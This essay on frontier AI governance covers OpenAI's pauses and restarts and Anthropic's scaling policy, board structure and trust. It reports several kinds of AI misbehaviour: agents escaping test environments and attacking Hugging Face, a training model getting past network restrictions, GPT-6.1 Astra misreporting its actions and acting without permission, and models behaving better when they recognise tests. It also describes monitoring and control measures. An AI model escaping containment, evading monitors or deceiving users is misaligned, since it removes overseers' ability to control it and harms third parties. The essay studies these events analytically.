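OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of this work fairly quickly, then considered the rest job by job. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the two-week pause public on 18 August, describing it in the past tense. The company's largest planned run was still on hold that day.

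Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

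The table lists the decisions that followed the attack. In its public accounts, OpenAI generally attributed these decisions to the company and did not name the person who made them.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided | Evidence published | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack; announced 18 August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | OpenAI | A description of new controls on 18 August | None mentioned by OpenAI |
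| 7 August | Pause in work on Astra that failed the stricter controls | OpenAI | A preliminary finding that Astra might be Critical | The White House had notice of the delayed release; outside tests promised before deployment |
| 28 August | Restart of the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Four days later: an outline of the new requirements and tests of Astra | None mentioned by OpenAI |
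| 20 September | Halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI | An account of the incident that caused the halt | None reported |
| 28 September (press report) | Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | A description of two weaknesses found in internal tests | None reported |
| About 1 October | Restart after 11 days | OpenAI | Training guidelines on 29 September; more detail on 18 November | None reported |

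OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had restarted the large run in August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. These included stronger isolation of the computers on which models run code, more monitoring, and higher standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also announced in the post that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

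The post described a test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack these instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while Astra never tried. In another test, when OpenAI's automatic reviewer blocked an action, Astra never tried to get around the block.

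These results are encouraging for Astra. They are much weaker evidence for restarting the run, because the larger runs OpenAI was holding back were for future versions of Astra, which nobody could yet test. OpenAI was predicting those versions' behaviour from Astra's, and any approval before training has to rely on this kind of forecast. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. A few weeks later, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether their models can recognise tests.

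OpenAI also wrote the standard that it then applied. In the Preparedness Framework, it expected to update its rules before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August, with Astra already under suspicion, it was still promising to revise the framework. On 1 September, it described the safeguards it thought necessary for a model as capable as Astra and concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release. Some of the stricter controls date from earlier in Astra's development, but nobody outside OpenAI knew in advance what a Critical model would have to satisfy. Neither the August nor the September post mentioned the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. They may have been involved, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had followed its documented approval process.

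On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions, gained limited access to the internet and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on OpenAI's later account, gives this date and reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. If the pause began on 20 September, it ended around 1 October.

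The incident exposed a gap in network controls that OpenAI had been strengthening for two months, whether or not the model belonged to the run restarted in August. The monitoring worked much better than it had in July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July attack, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The September figures are better evidence, because the replay tested the system on an attack OpenAI had already studied.

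The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra had a different cause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Only four weeks before, OpenAI had praised the earlier Astra for staying within its authorised scope. Good results from one model may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

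OpenAI told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. Although the company had refused to sell Astra, it hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for later models in the GPT-6 series.

### Vetoes, safety cases and automatic pauses

On 29 September, shortly before the restart, OpenAI published guidelines for approving frontier reinforcement learning. A team that wants to begin a run should first submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, under the guidelines several senior managers should review the safety case, including the head of the research area or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer should be able to veto the run. OpenAI had begun to put the recommendations into practice and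 expected to keep changing them.

The benefit of several vetoes depends on how independent the managers' judgements are. Suppose each of three managers would object to a dangerous run half the time. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all three miss the danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so at least one objects in 87.5% of cases. If all three rely on the same document and have the same reasons to want the model, their errors tend to coincide. When they coincide completely, the three catch only half of dangerous runs, as one manager would alone. Several vetoes also block more safe runs. If each manager wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, three independent managers would hold up 27% of safe runs, and managers who see this may become reluctant to object.

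A head of safety and a chief scientist probably disagree sometimes, so the rule is an improvement on a decision by one executive. But both work for the chief executive, and the Preparedness Framework reserves final decisions for him or his delegate, so a manager's veto holds only while he respects it.

Managers responsible for a run would also be judged in their performance reviews on its safety case and on the response to any incident. This brings their interests closer to the primary interest, because they could lose a bonus or a promotion over a careless approval. However, the same managers are also responsible for producing a better model and would still be rewarded for it. The change could even backfire, because managers whose reviews suffer after an incident have a reason to describe incidents as minor as well as to prevent them. Reviewers from outside the team would therefore need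 to see the original records. OpenAI's guidelines partly provide for this by recommending that developers store transcripts of agents' work where nobody can alter them.

The rule on alerts removes some discretion. OpenAI's August procedure required safety, security and research staff to respond to the most serious alerts, and the company expected them to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, just as a run that needed approval to continue would stop if nobody responded. However, the person who acknowledges an alert must still decide what to do. By November OpenAI had also built a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. The control works even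 if a research team has not built its own off switch.

In The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI acknowledges that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. It also says it regards safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover pre-training, so OpenAI may decide to begin training a successor well before anyone writes a safety case for it.

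OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how far it can trust the model, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. The model's alignment matters more once staff begin using it with company systems. The review before internal deployment covers a stage outside the committee's explicit power over release.

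Training happens in the first stage, so a review between stages comes after much of the training is over. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the foundation's committee, but "may" makes this optional. OpenAI could have required the committee to approve any restart after a serious incident, but it chose a looser arrangement.

OpenAI's stated principles are stricter than its approval procedure. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a post in which OpenAI argued that the world should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement unless it can be done safely, and that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". The approval process, which runs from the advisory group to the committee, includes no such choice. OpenAI maintains that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening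 today, so it has not broken its principle. But if that changes, the company's own staff will be the first who have to recognise it.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation. His office had accepted the foundation's committee as a safeguard a year earlier. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asks the San Francisco Superior Court to order changes and impose penalties under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

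The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It says the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also claims that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including one on OpenAI's internal systems.

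OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret by itself because it could include trivial incidents, and a company that looks hard for failures will find more of them. A list of the incidents with dates and consequences would resolve much of this uncertainty, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

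These allegations are made "based on information and belief", and no court has tested them yet. Bonta is an elected official who may gain from publicly confronting a powerful company. But employees have made a similar complaint. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the Times saw the messages.

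Staff also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. If the employees are right, Brockman helped decide how much security the tests needed. His large stake in the company put him among those with the most to gain from a prompt release.

In answer to the employees' accusations, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In its September post, OpenAI claimed that tests done after the July attack showed that the safeguards in its released products would have prevented it. This does not fully answer California's objection that OpenAI leaves these safeguards out when it tests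 and trains its models.

The Times noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed escapes from test environments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the company, called the problem in some sense specific to OpenAI but said the others were not much better.

### How much the pauses prove

The pauses are better evidence of OpenAI's caution than a promise would be, because they set back its research. A company that cared only about being first would have been tempted to fix the flaw and continue. In August OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that researchers whose runs fell short would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety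 rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

The cost is hard to estimate. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack, a tiny amount for a company of its size. The delay probably cost much more, but OpenAI did not put a price on it. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout August, so OpenAI never stopped all AI development.

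OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop in July. Its agents had attacked another business, its own research systems were exposed, and regulators and customers were watching, so a company concerned only with its legal liability might have paused too. The September halt is stronger evidence of concern for safety, because the model had done little apparent harm and OpenAI still stopped its most capable models for 11 days. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between. OpenAI gave up a launch, but it also had a commercial reason not to release a model that deceives its users, and Mowshowitz reports that Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business.

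A conflict of interest matters more when a company decides to restart training than when it decides to pause. Right after an incident, the danger is obvious and almost everyone agrees to stop. Weeks later, chips are idle, competitors are advancing, and the remaining risk is a matter of judgement. At the August press briefing where Glaese promised to wait, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. OpenAI felt this urgency while also deciding when its own safeguards were good enough.

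OpenAI has since described its pause as an example of choices it must make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's call for shared thresholds. That uncertainty creates pressure to restart training.

None of this makes either restart wrong. The engineers who rebuilt the research systems knew far more about them than any outsider could have learned in a few weeks, and the quick response on 20 September depended on people already inside the company. No outside committee could have reviewed an alert within three minutes, but a decision to restart training can take longer. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, which was more than six weeks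 after the second restart. The largest run had been on hold for at least ten days before 28 August, long enough for an outside reviewer to read the case for restarting it.

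## Anthropic's scaling policy and the pressure of competitors

Anthropic tried to decide in advance what safeguards its models would need, whereas OpenAI worked out the safeguards for a Critical model only when it already had one. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards and committed the company to stop training if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, largely because it did not expect its competitors to stop.

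### Who signs

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to describe the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft each report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting development or deployment. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

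The chief executive and the officer approve the decision, and the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, learn of it afterwards. The board and the trust must both approve the report, however, if "marginal risk" plays "a major role" in Anthropic's case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that Anthropic's own models add little danger because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway. Requiring more approval here is sensible, but the policy does not name anyone to decide whether the argument has played a major role, so a chief executive can avoid asking the board by relying on it a little less.

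Risk Reports cover released models and the riskier models in internal use, so Anthropic can begin pre-training a successor without writing a report. The officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", which could cover the start of a training run, but the policy does not list which decisions are relevant. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use is significantly more dangerous than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can help to build its successor in the meantime.

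The strongest internal check may be the number of employees who can see the evidence. Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report violations anonymously. Until July it had to show the full report to everyone with ordinary clearance.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training was fairly plain. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures fell behind. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

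Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with two lists. One contains the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following this second list unilaterally. The lists differ most for models that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to show that nobody, including a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive, could use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results.

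Anthropic also sets goals in a public roadmap, describes them as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds holes in its filters against biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic itself ran the comparison between the system and the outsiders.

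Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3.0 of its scaling policy. Its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models had arrived before a longer laboratory trial ended. Anthropic also said that the federal government had done little, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards the old policy implied for future models, since the research institute RAND had judged that protection against the most capable states was not currently possible. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing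 development*.

Anthropic argued in the policy that a pause by careful developers alone can leave everyone less safe, an argument it later repeated in its June essay. It also warned that developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge before the pledge had forced it to stop anything.

Critics regard this as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the earlier commitments and that abandoning them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments and argued for dropping them, thinks that promising specific measures was a mistake.

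Anthropic's own review of the old policy supports the critics' case. It concluded that the policy had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. Engineers worked on those safeguards partly because a launch depended on them. A public goal also puts some pressure on a company, but missing it does not delay a model's release.

Anthropic kept part of the pledge in an appendix about competitors. If it has a model above its automated research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are containing the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies to a close race against rivals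 whose precautions are poor or unknown. That is the most likely case, since Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but the same people would make that decision.

### Measuring its own models

These promises depend on whether Anthropic's models have crossed the automated research threshold, and Anthropic decides whether they have. That decision also affects whether Anthropic must commission an outside review, which it must do if a report covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence. Banks that calculate their own risks with their own models have a similar conflict.

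A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings two years' progress, if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and if the trend looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in total, so a doubled year would bring a gain of about 81 times. Anthropic compares the current pace with the one it would expect without much help from AI, which it has to estimate because nobody can observe it any more.

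An earlier version of the policy also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, and the current policy has no entry-level threshold.

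Anthropic revised the definition of doubled progress in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway loop. This reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic published it with the change. But under this definition, AI models could take over most of the research, people could lose their detailed understanding of it, and the threshold would still not be crossed.

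In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. No outside assessor had published a check of that finding, but the closest independent evidence supported it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the think tank IFP (2026) notes that tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August, although Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested one. METR's later estimate, from November, has a confidence interval that includes a doubling. Anthropic's conclusion in September was defensible, but evidence this imprecise leaves much to the judgment of whoever interprets it.

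Anthropic also relied on its own models to rate its index of AI-led research, and it has reasons to want both a high figure, which impresses investors, and a low one, which supports the view that the threshold is still some way off. Chan and colleagues propose measures that don't need an AI rater, including the number of researchers, the use of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. An auditor could check these against a company's accounts. They would be harder to dispute, though they would not show whether a model had good research judgement.

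Poor testing can also make a model look safer than it is. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had run some evaluations without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model was low. Outsiders know about the lapse only because Anthropic reported it.

### What a rival changes

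A calculation with invented numbers shows how much of the argument from competition is sound. Suppose a training run would bring a gain of 20 and has a probability *p* of causing a harm of 1,000, measured in the same unit. Someone who counts all the harm should approve the run only if 1,000*p* is less than 20, so the risk must be below 2%.

If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, because most victims would be strangers, it compares 20 with 100*p* and accepts any risk up to 20%. If waiting would also cost it 10 in business lost to a rival, going ahead is worth 30 to the company, and it accepts any risk up to 30%.

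A rival also matters for a reason unrelated to the company's own profit. Suppose the rival would cause the same harm half the time whatever the company did. The company's run then makes a difference only in the other half of cases, so it adds an expected harm of 500*p*. With all of that added harm counted, the run is worth doing if the risk is below 4%.

| What the decision-maker counts | Condition for going ahead | Highest acceptable risk |
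|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 20 > 1,000*p* | 2% |
| All the added harm, if a rival would cause it half the time anyway | 20 > 500*p* | 4% |
| A tenth of the harm | 20 > 100*p* | 20% |
| A tenth of the harm, plus 10 lost to a rival by waiting | 30 > 100*p* | 30% |

The valid part of the argument from competition raises the acceptable risk from 2% to 4%. Ignoring other people's losses raises it much further, to 20%. Counting business that would otherwise have gone to another company raises it to 30%, even though those customers would still have had a product. The rival's behaviour alone would justify a 20% risk only if the rival would cause the harm 90% of the time.

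Anthropic could reply that the calculation leaves out the benefit of having a careful company at the frontier. That benefit may be real, and it belongs with the gains. In the example where the rival causes harm half the time, a 20% risk would be acceptable if Anthropic's position were worth another 80 to the world, four times the direct gain from the run. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the policy requires its report to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe the benefits of continuing, but not to quantify those benefits.

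The calculation also treats the rival's conduct as fixed, but the rival may be making the same calculation about Anthropic, with each company citing the other as its reason to continue.

### Races and trust

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this interaction in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

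When two teams know each other's strength and the leader is ahead by *d*, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. It will hold back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is large enough. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers it to 40%. With no enmity, both teams take every precaution.

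In the race model, a team that bears all the harm from its own disaster still takes large risks, because it also wants to avoid losing the race. Reckless approval therefore doesn't depend on pushing harm onto strangers, as the worked example can make it seem. The model supports one part of Anthropic's policy, since a developer with a long lead has room to be careful. But it also shows why a promise that lapses when the lead shrinks is weak, because that is when the danger is greatest. Amodei (2026) discusses a related problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks Anthropic can raise other companies' standards more effectively if it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

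Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities. *Racing to Ruin*, a newer paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, gives a more complicated answer, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (*Import AI 468*). In its model, two firms develop a technology that may at some point destroy both their businesses, and each can stop. If they can monitor each other precisely, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster is certain.

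Anthropic's appendix on competitors resembles stopping second, since one of its two promises to delay requires strong evidence that all the relevant rivals are already containing the risk. The 2023 pledge was closer to an offer to stop first. In the model, a firm that stops first is betting that its rival is the kind of firm that will follow, so a reputation for keeping promises has real value, and Mowshowitz's complaint about broken trust has practical as well as moral weight. The model covers only two firms and assumes a known relationship between technology and danger, so it cannot show how much trust Anthropic lost in February. Clark concludes that any slowdown needs companies to share information and a way to verify what they share. He has an interest in making the slowdown a task for the whole industry, but his conclusion does follow from the model.

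### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to IFP, the request depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

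IFP found some evidence for the claim about automation but thought the other two claims rested more on qualitative argument. It also criticised the signatories for giving no specific justification and for leaving "pacing" vague. IFP's own definition is broad enough that companies could be pacing their research while AI improved much faster than it does today.

The letter makes sense as a sign of good faith. People who believe that their employers are in a race, and that no employer can safely stop first, ought to ask for an outside body that can check on everyone, which is what the models suggest they need. Many of them probably own shares whose value could fall if governments slowed the work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which discusses Anthropic's similar appeal in June, even argues that the company understated the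 risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

The opposite view is that the appeals were easy to make and well timed. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for a share sale when the letter came out. Critics questioned the sincerity of the June appeal more than that of the letter. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the appeal was "a genuine call to slow down". A personal blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), observes that a pause is convenient for a company that would keep earning billions during it. The same suspicion can apply to the letter, since signing it required no sacrifice and did not oblige anyone to slow down.

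Timing is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's share sale does not explain why people at other companies signed. Warnings of danger may suggest to investors that a product is powerful, but they also invite regulation, which investors usually dislike. Anthropic's actions when restraint conflicted with its commercial interests are more informative.

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. "A six-week delay is very substantial," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic moved staff from building models to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei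 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It had also postponed the full internal deployment of another frontier model.

The delay is better evidence of good faith than a signature. It also weakens Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge, because the company has now delayed on its own, with competitors close behind, after saying it could not promise to do so. Still, an executive can stop once without promising to stop every time. Anthropic also still decides whether to extend or end the delay.

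Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, after falling below their offer price the week before. One day's trading can have many causes, and investors may have considered a six-week delay minor. But if they did welcome the caution, shareholder pressure is a weaker excuse for haste than executives tend to assume.

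*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will impose a wait of 14 days on itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposed. Amodei argues that even this prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, and says the period may grow.

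## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust after the stock market listing

Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce a waiting period that the company set for itself. Its executives answer to a board of seven directors, and Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to elect a majority of the directors. The trustees own no shares, but almost everyone else with influence over Anthropic does, and the market has repriced those shares every trading day since the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

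### Five trustees and a single share

Anthropic designed the trust for five people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted to insulate them from any financial interest in its success. Under the published rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust had four trustees in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, thinks the trust looks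 like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In a dispute over a training run, the trustees would have to weigh technical evidence that specialists disagree about, and Anthropic's staff would know that evidence best.

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The move may have been entirely proper, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a secondary interest even if trustees are kept from holding its shares.

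The trustees act through a single share of a special class, Class T, which lets them elect and remove certain directors. It pays them nothing, they cannot sell it, and it generally gives them no vote on ordinary shareholder business. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of directors the trustees elect was to grow in stages.

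NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* says the trust chooses four of the seven directors, but the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale limits its control over one of those four seats. According to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who could cast the deciding vote, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

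Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be made up of independent directors. It exempts any "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. According to a Reuters report on KSL, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's power to elect most of the board is therefore the legal basis for the committee's makeup, even though the committee can deny the trust that majority.

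The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Both hold seats that the trust fills, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter from early October.

### The founders' half of the votes

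Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N, which generally has no vote. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which pays nothing and carries votes only on limited matters. Founder LLC holds Class F, a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues.

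Seven co-founders run Founder LLC, with one vote each: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four of them can decide how to vote the share. Those four can therefore choose the three directors whom the trust does not elect, even if every other shareholder votes against their choices.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want faster growth, since even a fund that bought every public share could not replace a cautious chief executive. But outside shareholders could not remove a reckless one either.

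Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point, but he expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI. Kaplan forecasts that the choice about letting AI train its successors will come between 2027 and 2030, so the founders will probably still be in control when Anthropic has to make it.

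As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit with the interests of people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose, according to NDTV Profit. Directors can cite this warning if shareholders complain about a vote against a training run, but they can also claim that a vote for the run serves the same purpose, because the law does not specify how to balance the three and Anthropic has wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit.

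The table sets out who can make each decision.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board can overrule them |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board |
| Elect or remove three directors | The trust |
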